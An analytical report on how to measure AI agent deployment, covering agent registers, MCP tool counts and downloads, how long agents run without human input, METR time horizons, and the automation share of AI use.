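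In other cases, many agents share one identity. Web Bot Auth identifies agents by the address of their keys, which normally belong to the provider. If a provider signs for a million users' agents with keys at one address, those agents add only one to a count of addresses. Several agents in a blockchain register can also list the same wallet, and the blockchain doesn't show which of them earned an x402 payment sent there.

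Merging several agents into one identity is sometimes useful. If a provider has a bug that affects every agent it runs, a website that knows the provider's address can block them all at once. But a site that wants to stop a single misbehaving agent without cutting off the provider's other users needs a more specific ID.

### Judging open registers

The number of ERC-8004 entries is close to useless as a measure of agents in use, since around 93% of them lack a valid file that lists a service. Counting only the entries that list one is better, but that still mostly measures how many owners filled in a form. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test for whether an agent is live, and that search tools hide the entries that fail it. If the test involved calling the service and checking the reply, the count of entries that passed would be much closer to the number of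 agents that respond, though it still wouldn't show how many acted for a real user.

The data are much more readily available, because anyone can read the blockchain and see new entries almost immediately. But the details are stored in files elsewhere that can change or disappear, and Liu describes the data as difficult to analyse in practice.

Open registers are also very easy to inflate. Registration on Base costs little more than the network fee. If each registration cost 2.7 cents, ten times the median fee for a review, someone could add another 173,473 entries for about $4,700. Listing a service in each file would add almost nothing to the cost. If a test called each service, fake entries would cost somewhat more, though one cheap server could answer for thousands of agents. Operators can also hide agents by not registering them, because registration is voluntary.

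Web Bot Auth is open in the same way, since anyone with a web address can publish a key. But each signature comes with a request, so counting signed requests at least measures actual activity. A website's operator can count them from its own records, though one task may involve many requests.

### Judging gated registers

In a gated register, such as a company directory or Cloudflare's list of signed agents, somebody decides whom to admit. The register's validity depends on what that gatekeeper checks and how often. A company directory could give a good count of approved agents if the company names a responsible person for each one and closes unused accounts. If nobody removes old test accounts, they will accumulate much as placeholders do on a blockchain.

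The organization that registers or authenticates agents usually also controls who sees the data. Cloudflare's bot directory is public, but a company's own directory normally isn't, so a regulator would have to ask for the figures. The regulator would learn more from the number of agents that signed in last month with permission to make payments or delete records than from the total number of accounts.

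Outsiders can't inflate the count in a gated register unless the gatekeeper lets them in. The gatekeeper can inflate it, for instance by giving one agent a separate account for each task, and a company that sells agents may want a high count. A company that wants a low count can let several agents share an account or use employees' logins. Both practices are harder to hide from an auditor than an unregistered agent on a home computer, because the sign-ins leave records.

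Banks are probably the best place to start. Gong notes that in conventional finance, a software agent can't become a counterparty until someone opens an account, passes identity checks and accepts liability. Banks therefore already know which customer is behind each transfer and would mainly need to record whether an agent started it. They could then report how many large transfers agents started each month, and for what share of these they could trace both the agent and the person responsible for it. The total would still leave out agents that pass for their owners.

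## The tools that agents can connect to

An agent's tools determine what it can open. A company's sign-in records can show that an agent opened a mailbox, but not what else it could have opened. Developers publish many agent tools openly, so researchers can count them, sort them by what they do and track how often people download them.

### How a server gives an agent its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers agents one or more tools, usually for a single system such as a calendar or a database. The server can run on the user's computer or a remote one.

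Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

1. The developer adds GitHub's MCP server to the agent's configuration file.
2. The agent's software reads the file, connects to the server and asks which tools it offers.
3. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the inputs it needs. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, list "get_issue", "get_file_contents" and "create_pull_request" among them. The first two read a problem report and a file, and the third proposes a change to the code.
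4. The software passes the descriptions to the model, which can then call the tools through the server.

Without the third tool, the agent could read the code but couldn't propose changes through this server. If the developer gave the server a read-only access key, the third tool would still appear in the list but would fail. The list is therefore an upper limit on what the agent can do through the server.

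A server also rarely offers everything the service behind it can do. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers, whose tools covered a median of 19% of the available operations.

### Sorting 177,436 tools

Stein started with 73,338 possible MCP servers, mostly from GitHub and a directory called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude identified the tools from the servers' written descriptions, so the total can include tools that never worked.

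Claude then classified each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Claude also classified each server as narrow-purpose if it works within one constrained environment, or general-purpose if it gives access to an open environment such as the web. Stein gives an example of each combination of tool and server type.

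| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through a biomedical question | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website's accessibility | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

To check the labels, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the impact labels but only 72% of the generality labels. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.7 for impact and 0.3 for generality. The split between narrow and general tools is therefore much less reliable than the split between reading and acting.

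### From reading to acting

Action tools are a minority of published tools but account for most downloads. The table covers November 2024 to February 2026.

| | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, of any type | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads. The summary on the institute's website, also by Stein, gives the starting share as 24%. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action. Stein attributes the shift mainly to tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

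Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein estimated the stakes of each tool's use by matching tools to occupations and using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools matched medium-stakes occupations. High-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicted, but that pattern explained only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so exceeding its prediction means little. The survey also rates occupations rather than tools, so a rating may not reflect what a particular tool does. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

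The study's location data are less dependable. The United States accounts for about half of downloads in the results section but 57% in the conclusion. China's share is 5% in one place and 11% in another, perhaps because the first figure covers action tools and the second covers all types. The breakdown for action tools uses only 528 servers from one package registry, PyPI, whose users are mostly Western.

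### Watching for payment tools

Stein also applied the method to payments in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The trial was part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. Claude rated each server on a five-point scale, from having no payment function to executing payments directly. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

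That is a 34-fold increase, but the total number of tools rose 36-fold over the same period, from about 4,888. Payment servers therefore seem to have grown roughly in line with tools overall. Their number is also weak evidence of how much money agents move. Hodge estimated that agents moved very little on x402. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that on 1 April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still saw firms' deployment of agentic tools as limited.

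Stein recommends using tool counts for early scanning, to help authorities decide what to investigate through interviews and usage data. According to *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England plans to monitor AI through a regular survey of firms, among other sources. Tool counts could complement that survey, because it can cover payment agents only once somebody has thought to include a question about them.

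Stein's examples suggest that public tools can give several months' warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots in April and August 2025. A server for Coinbase wallets appeared on GitHub in January 2025, about three months before the official version.

In these cases the early tool did foreshadow something, but Stein doesn't report how many other early tools led nowhere. Chidambaram and colleagues found a possible false alarm. GitHub projects about compliance with the EU's AI Act rose from 3 before 2026 to 307 in the following months. The words "meok" and "labs" are among the most characteristic of these projects, so many of them may come from one publisher. A regulator who saw a similar jump in payment tools would need to check who published them before concluding that demand had grown.

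### What a download records

Stein uses downloads to approximate use, but has download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The download data come from npm and PyPI, the main registries developers use to install JavaScript and Python packages.

Download counts measure how often a server is installed, not how much it is used. A company that installs the server on a new virtual machine for every job can produce a thousand downloads from a thousand jobs, while someone who installs it once and uses it every day for a year produces one. Provider records of tool calls don't have this problem, but they are harder to obtain.

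Download counts also miss remote servers, which users connect to without installing anything. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that remote-only servers grew from 42.6% of the official MCP registry on 14 July 2026 to 49.7% on 22 August. If that continues, download counts will cover a shrinking share of the market.

The tool count and the downloads also leave out private tools. In accounts that the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer collected from people who build with MCP, companies' internal servers got more use than public ones. A bank's internal tool for moving customers' money, for example, would matter more to a regulator than most of the tools on GitHub.

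Even for public servers, nobody can tell from a download which tools the agent used. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so the action share depends on how developers divide up their tools.

Suppose an email server has eight tools for reading and two for sending, and a browser server has five for reading pages and 15 for acting on them. If people install each server 100 times, the method counts 3,000 uses, of which 1,700, or 57%, are actions. Now suppose the browser's developer merges the 15 action tools into one tool with 15 options. The method then counts 1,600 uses, of which 300, or 19%, are actions, even though the agents can do the same things as before.

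Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers, with the top 13 accounting for 79.3% of npm downloads and 42.9% of PyPI downloads. Labelling errors may therefore not average out. If Claude had wrongly labelled one server as general-purpose and that server grew from nothing to 10% of downloads, that mistake alone could produce the whole rise from 41% to 50%.

Stein also collected each server's description only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. A server that began with reading tools and added action tools in mid-2025 would count as an action server from its launch. The trend therefore reflects people switching between servers, but not existing servers adding new kinds of tools.

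Stein compared the downloads with usage counts from Smithery, which include remotely hosted servers. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads, so the downloads seem to overrepresent developers somewhat. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

### Servers that don't start

More recent counts are larger than Stein's, but they use different definitions of a server. Tounoussi and colleagues searched directories, package registries and public code for possible servers. Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub for projects related to MCP and got 325,580 results, many of them duplicates. Removing these, along with empty, inactive and apparently experimental projects, left about a tenth of the results.

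| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February 2026 | Checked servers with described tools | 19,388 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June 2026 | Active GitHub projects related to MCP | 33,319 |
| Tounoussi and colleagues | June 2026 | Possible server projects | 78,302 |
| Afsar | August 2026 | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 |

The differences between these rows don't measure growth. Tounoussi and colleagues also have 284,845 tool records, but the same tool can appear twice, once from a directory and once from their own test of the server.

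Afsar tracked a single source, the official registry, and found that it grew by 46% in 39 days, from 16,548 servers to 24,135. To see how many worked, Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run locally and install through npm, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 195 (48.8%) started and responded, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed login details that Afsar didn't supply, and two were no longer available. Some of the 53 presumably work for users with the login details, so the share that could work is higher. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 66.7% started.

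Remote servers can disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the open internet, found that 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable about three days later. Many were temporary installations on shared hosting platforms, so a registry updated monthly could list servers that lasted only a few days.

Duplicates inflate the totals as well. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) combined two public lists with 2,112 entries and found that 236 were repeats. Copies under new names are harder to find. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 7,508 MCP projects using two measures of similarity and checked samples by hand. Of the highly similar pairs, 60% were true copies by one measure and 85% by the other. These percentages cover only the highly similar pairs,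 so they don't show what fraction of all tools are copies.

Afsar found no near-identical tool descriptions on different servers. People may be copying the code and rewriting the description, which would explain both results. If so, removing duplicates by description would miss the copies.

AI has also made servers much easier to produce. Stein found signs of AI coding agents in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the method only detects labelled traces such as an agent's name in a project's history. When a developer can produce a server in an afternoon, a rise in the number of servers is weaker evidence that anyone needs them, even though a server written by an agent can work as well as any other.

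Configuration files in public projects are better evidence of demand, since they show which servers developers chose to connect. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 entries in these files and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. They stress that a configured connection doesn't prove that an agent ever used it.

### One browser or a thousand tools

The number of tools would be a poor measure of reach even if every tool worked. Suppose one agent has 1,000 tools, each for a single action on a different website, and another has only three, for reading web pages, clicking on them and typing into them. The second agent can use the same 1,000 websites and most others, including any where its user is logged in, but the first would score more than 300 times higher on a tool count.

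An agent can do many different things with general tools because it can combine them in sequence. If every page has 20 things to click, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten clicks. Nearly all are pointless, but a few book a flight or close an account. A tool that runs code is similarly versatile, since a script can contact any online service the agent has a password for.

O'Reilly lists two browser tools among the ten most popular MCP servers and notes that many services have no usable API. An agent with a browser can still use these services through their websites. The main limits on the agent are the logins it has, the websites' defences and any approvals its user requires.

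As general tools spread, developers may stop publishing narrow ones, and the count could level off while agents' reach keeps growing. Agents might also write their own tools as they need them and never publish them, and Stein says the method would then no longer be useful. Publication shows little sign of slowing yet. Chidambaram and colleagues found that new projects peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then fell by about 15% a month, but they think newer projects hadn't had time to pass their activity filter. The official registry's growth that summer supports this explanation.

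### Tracking skills instead

Stein suggests monitoring skills, which are written workflows for doing particular tasks with an agent's tools. A browser tool looks the same whether an agent uses it to compare hotels or file tax returns. A published skill for filing tax returns would identify the task, so monitoring skills could show which sectors agents are entering.

Kim and colleagues collected 12,447 skills from 1,353 projects. Developer tooling accounted for 59.1% of them, so for now counting skills would show about the same concentration in software as counting tools. Ten developers wrote 29.1% of the skills, and Kim and colleagues found near-copies among skills too.

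A skill can be little more than a text file, so it is even easier to mass-produce than a server. Users can also type the same instructions into a prompt, and a more capable model may not need them. The number of skills could therefore fall while agents take on more kinds of work. Skills seem more useful for spotting when agents first take on a new task than for measuring how many agents perform it.

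### Judging raw counts

The number of published tools is a poor measure of use or reach. It works better as an early sign that a new kind of action has become possible, and for that purpose the first working server matters more than later ones.

Availability is this measure's strength. Anyone can download the whole official registry on any day, and Tounoussi and colleagues have released their data publicly.

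Tool counts are also easy to inflate. Afsar found a real server with 300 tools, and about 600 servers of that size would match Stein's entire total. Because Stein's method takes tools from written descriptions, a forger might only need to write the descriptions and give each project a star. A developer can just as easily hide a tool by keeping it private.

The way companies divide their services into tools also adds noise to the counts. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that one company, Zapier, lists 30,000 tools for 7,000 services, about a sixth as many tools as Stein found in total.

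### Judging downloads

Downloads are a more valid measure than raw counts because they at least show that a person or program installed the server. They are most informative about correlated failure. When 13 servers account for most npm downloads, a faulty or malicious update to one of them could affect a large share of the agents that use public tools.

npm and PyPI both provide download statistics, but PyPI's location data reached Stein several months late. The AI Security Institute also has a public dashboard of monthly installations, which covers November 2024 to February 2026.

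Download counts are easy to inflate. Stein's total had reached about 14 million a month, so doubling it would take roughly five extra downloads a second, which one computer could probably manage. A company could also keep its count low by installing from a private copy of the package, because the public statistics don't include those downloads.

### Judging the action share

The action share comes closest to measuring agents' access. Its rise from 27% to 65% is probably too large to be explained by ordinary labelling errors, and a similar rise among company servers makes it more credible. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on a few popular servers and on how developers divide up their tools.

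The action category is also broad, covering both editing a draft on a laptop and sending cryptocurrency. Stein suggests that future versions separate actions by how reversible and consequential they are, which would make the measure better reflect the harm a single call could do.

Outsiders can reproduce the action share because Stein published the instructions given to Claude. However, they would have to classify thousands of tools each time. Developers could make this easier by using MCP's optional labels, which mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Afsar found no such labels on 58.8% of the tools in the random sample. A regulator would also have to check the labels, because a developer could mark a destructive tool as read-only.

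A developer can also lower the action share without misreporting anything, by merging action tools or adding more tools for reading. The number of agents with permission to make payments or delete records would be harder to change in this way, but only the organisations that grant those permissions could count these agents.

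## How long agents work on production tasks

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, and the time it works alone affects how much it can do before anyone notices a mistake. An agent that sends 100 wrong emails a minute will send 75 in 45 seconds and 4,500 in 45 minutes. Companies and researchers have therefore tried to measure how long agents work, but their figures cover four different things:

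- clock time without human input
- the number of steps the agent takes in that time, such as tool calls
- the time a person would need for the same task
- the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate in tests

### Forty minutes of work or waiting

Suppose a company starts two coding agents at noon, both running the same model. The first moves a payment service to a new version of the software it depends on. It edits 25 files, runs tests, fixes what fails and stops at 12:40. An experienced engineer would have needed eight hours. The second agent runs a slow test program, waits 39 minutes for it to finish, reports the result and also stops at 12:40.

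| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time without human input | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Steps | 150 | 2 |
| Time a person would need | 8 hours | 5 minutes, plus the wait |
| Time horizon of the model | 12 hours | 12 hours |

The first agent made 25 changes that could have broken the company's payments, while the second changed nothing, yet the two look equally autonomous by clock time. They also have the same time horizon, because that measures how the model performs in tests, not the job it is doing.

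A short run can still do harm. An agent that reschedules a dentist appointment by email might finish in under a minute, but nobody can take back the email once it is sent.

Even specialists confuse how long an agent runs with its time horizon. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by Jellyfish Research, a company that sells analytics for software teams, cites a finding from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. The study then predicts that agents will be able to run for as long as four hours on one task by the end of 2026. But METR's finding is about time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

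### Claude Code's turns

The best-known data on clock time come from the study Anthropic published in February 2026, which measures turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Approval requests aren't listed as ending a turn, so a turn may include time spent waiting for someone to approve an action.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users grew. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, Anthropic's chart shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

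The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, can fall even when the number of long turns stays the same. Suppose users make 100,000 turns in a week, of which 100 last longer than 45 minutes and 200 last longer than 35. The 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. Then new users join and add another 100,000 turns a week, all under 35 minutes. The top thousandth is now 200 turns out of 200,000, so the 99.9th percentile falls to 35 minutes, even though the original users still leave their agents alone for just as long.

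Faster models also shorten turns. If a model spends 30 minutes of a 45-minute turn writing and 15 minutes waiting for other programs, a model that writes 2.5 times as fast finishes in 27 minutes. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" with that speed-up. Splitting the work among subagents (agents that the main agent starts) also shortens the turn without involving a person more often.

The median has a different weakness, because many turns may involve no action at all. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used an outside tool in a week of June 2026. If Claude Code is similar, about four turns in ten are just answers, and a rise in quick questions would lower the median.

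### Who counts as the human

Measuring how long an agent works without human input requires knowing which messages came from a human. The software around an agent also sends messages to the model, such as reminders and scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent, and often labels them as coming from the user. *TraceDance* (2026) separates human messages from these automated ones in recorded sessions of Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. People wrote 74.8% of the "user" messages in the Claude Code sessions but only 30.8% in the OpenClaw sessions.

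This greatly affects how autonomous OpenClaw appears. An average session had 22.2 tool calls and 10.7 input messages, or about two calls per message. Counting only the 3.3 messages that people wrote gives nearly seven calls per message. Similarly, an agent that a timer wakes every half hour could appear in the data as 48 short turns a day or as one 24-hour stretch without human input.

Anthropic's turn durations cover only interactive use of Claude Code. They leave out unattended jobs that start automatically, which may include some of the longest runs.

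### Later measurements

Two later studies measured Claude Code turns without Anthropic's internal data. Jellyfish Research used data from its customers' installations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

| Source | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
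| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Eight months to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

All three studies found that most turns are very short and a few are very long, which is good evidence for that general pattern. The differences between the rows are much weaker evidence of a trend, because each study covers different users. Jellyfish Research also counts in whole minutes and adds one to every turn, so its median of one minute is the lowest value its formula can produce. The dataset collected by Baumann and colleagues has about 229,000 prompts, so at most about 229 turns can lie above the 99.9th percentile, and a few unusual developers could change that percentile's value.

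Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of its longest turns and found that some consisted mostly of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. The long turns also seem to have produced less per minute than shorter ones. Turns above the 99.9th percentile, which lasted at least 94 minutes, produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as turns below the 90th percentile, but most of those shorter turns probably lasted only a minute or two.

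Companies that sell agents have also publicised much longer runs. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes an agent that built a chat platform in 36 hours. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an uninterrupted run of about 25 hours. These examples show that customers can now get runs of this length from ordinary products, which is useful to know when watching for the first appearance of a new risk. Because the companies chose the examples, we can't tell from them how common such runs are.

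Hours added up across several agents can be mistaken for the length of a single agent's run. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns in a day by June 2026. They did this by running many agents at once, so no single agent need have worked for more than a few hours. Total hours do help show how much attention people can give to agents' work. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so even researchers who did nothing but supervise could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes.

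### Estimating the human time

OpenAI has also used an AI model to estimate how long a person would need to complete each request in the records of a random 0.1% sample of individual Codex users. By May 2026, 70.2% of these users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. OpenAI describes the estimates as "directional rather than exact".

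Johnston and colleagues report that the share above eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of the year. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a commentary on their paper, gives a starting value of 2.1%, which would make the rise twelvefold. The share above one hour was 35.4% in December 2025.

The share of users with at least one long request can rise without requests getting longer. Suppose 1% of all requests involve more than eight hours of human work. A user who makes two requests has a 2% chance of making at least one that long, while a user who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use alone could therefore produce almost exactly the rise OpenAI reports. That would take a fifteenfold increase in requests per user within five months, which seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could explain part of the growth. Reporting the share of requests above eight hours would avoid this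 problem.

The estimate also depends on a guess about what a person would have done without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used AI models to judge the work of 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

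### Step limits in 2025

Surveys of developers give the best baseline for the number of steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among 60 agents in production or pilot use, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. (The body of the paper says "fewer than 10" rather than "at most 10".)

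The limits were mostly deliberate. Teams in the interviews said they restricted their agents to keep them reliable, and in 16 of the 20 teams, developers had fixed the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

With 60 answers, sampling error alone is about 12 percentage points either way. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and the survey ended in October 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

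More recent data on coding agents show surprisingly similar averages. *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses recorded use of Claude and Codex, reports around eight steps and 11 tool calls per request. The two studies may define a "step" differently, and averages are of little use for judging the longest runs. Even so, the 36-hour showcases are not evidence that agents now typically take hundreds of steps between instructions.

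An agent that takes few steps may still run for a long time. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent could work while nobody was waiting for it, and some teams processed requests in overnight batches. A ten-step agent can therefore finish hours before anyone sees the result.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is measured with tests, so it is a capability evaluation, not a deployment indicator. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, describes the basic method.

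1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If the horizon is *h*, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

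1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. METR later estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest entry on METR's tracker, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from May 2026, was 16 hours or more. METR warned at the same time that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer works well for the most capable models. METR also has not measured every major release.

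The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, and a model's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original scale. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised would need to know which of these groups a task belonged to.

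METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work because they come with clear instructions and a program can score the result. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically. METR's professionals were also new to the projects, so an employee who already knew the project would probably need less time than METR's figure suggests.

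### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic argues that its data point to a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could rise quickly through changes in settings and habits, and the risks that come with it could become live without a new model release as a warning.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours measures how long tasks take human professionals, while the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes at the time, measures how long Claude works by the clock. Subtracting one from the other therefore makes no sense. If Claude works seven times as fast as METR's professionals, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the gap disappears. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but still takes them to suggest an overhang, with practice lagging behind capability.

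Using the median turn instead wouldn't help. A 45-second median mostly reflects what people ask agents to do, so it doesn't show that agents are underused.

The comparison also assumes a success rate that few users would accept. If *β* were 1, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, so nobody knows the true figure. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 might reasonably check on it every few minutes, even if it can often complete a day's work.

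Anthropic has two better arguments. The first is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas growth driven by capability should have come in jumps. But its chart shows a seven-day average, which softens jumps, and users may take weeks to trust a new model. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99.9th percentile did jump, rising above 150 minutes soon after customers began using Claude Opus 4.7. It then settled near 90 minutes, within the range recorded for Opus 4.6.

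Anthropic's second argument draws on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which shows that people could intervene less and still get better results. But Anthropic also released better models in those months, so autonomy and capability may have risen together, with no gap between them.

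OpenAI's later data suggest that any overhang is limited, at least for long research tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. At a hypothetical success rate of 80% on such tasks, agents would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

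These figures have their own weaknesses. An AI classifier estimated the human time and judged the outcome, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, since a researcher might step in to save time or because the goal has changed, so the data don't measure how often the agent would have failed without help.

A direct test would rerun real tasks that people had supervised, using copies of the same projects and no human input, and compare the results. An overhang exists if the unsupervised runs do about as well, at a success rate users would accept. Until someone runs such a test, the claim of an overhang is plausible for some tasks but unproven in general. Baumann and colleagues also give reason for doubt, having found that only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into users' commits.

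### Judging the measure

Clock time is a weak measure of autonomy because it includes waiting and falls when models get faster. It works better as a limit on how long a mistake can continue unnoticed if nobody is watching during the turn. The number of steps between human messages is a better measure of autonomy, especially when limited to actions that change something. The estimated time a person would need for the same task measures how ambitious the requests are, not how much the agent does alone.

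These lengths are most relevant to accidents that build up over many steps, such as when an agent misunderstands its task and keeps spending money or deleting files. They are of little use for detecting a determined criminal, whose runs would be lost among millions of ordinary ones.

The most informative data is hard to get. Anthropic and OpenAI hold it and decide what to publish, and their main figures so far come from separate studies with different definitions. SWE-chat is open to everyone and still growing, but it covers only about 700 open-source projects. METR publishes its raw data and code, though a single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

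Clock time is also easy to inflate. With one tool call, an agent can start a program that does nothing for two hours. If a product handles a million turns a day, about 1,000 of these idle runs could fill the top thousandth of turns by duration. At 5,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens, they would cost $25 a day. The median is much harder to move because a large share of all turns would have to change.

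Cursor's public profiles display each user's longest-running agent, which gives some users a reason to want long runs. In *The record for the longest-running agent*, a bug report on the company's forum, a user complains that a run of about 8.4 hours is missing. Run length also depends partly on settings. In *Share your experience with Long-running Agents*, another Cursor user describes giving an agent a three-hour limit for a small task. The agent took much longer than Claude Code did on the same request, and the quality was similar.

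A company could lower the figure just as easily. If a regulator capped turn length, the company could have its agents ask "Continue?" every ten minutes and let employees click without reading. It could also split a long job among subagents and report each one separately.

A better indicator would be the monthly number of runs in which an agent took more than, say, 100 actions that changed something before a person sent it a message. Cautious new users wouldn't lower that number, idle time wouldn't raise it, and a faster model wouldn't change it unless people also gave it more to do. Only the companies that run the agents could count these runs, and they would have to record which messages people wrote.

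## The share of AI use that is automation

How long an agent works alone depends partly on whether someone hands it a whole task or works through the task with it. Anthropic calls the first "automation" and the second "augmentation". The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks the share of each.

### Five patterns of use

For the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used a million conversations from one week in December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Claude removed those with no link to any occupation's tasks and sorted the rest into five patterns.

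| Pattern | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over the task with little back-and-forth | Put a technical document into a particular format |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over the task and reports what happens | Fix a script, then fix the next error it gives |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines the work together with Claude | Draft a marketing strategy, then add concrete metrics |
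| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for an explanation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check their own work | Check the logic of a database query |

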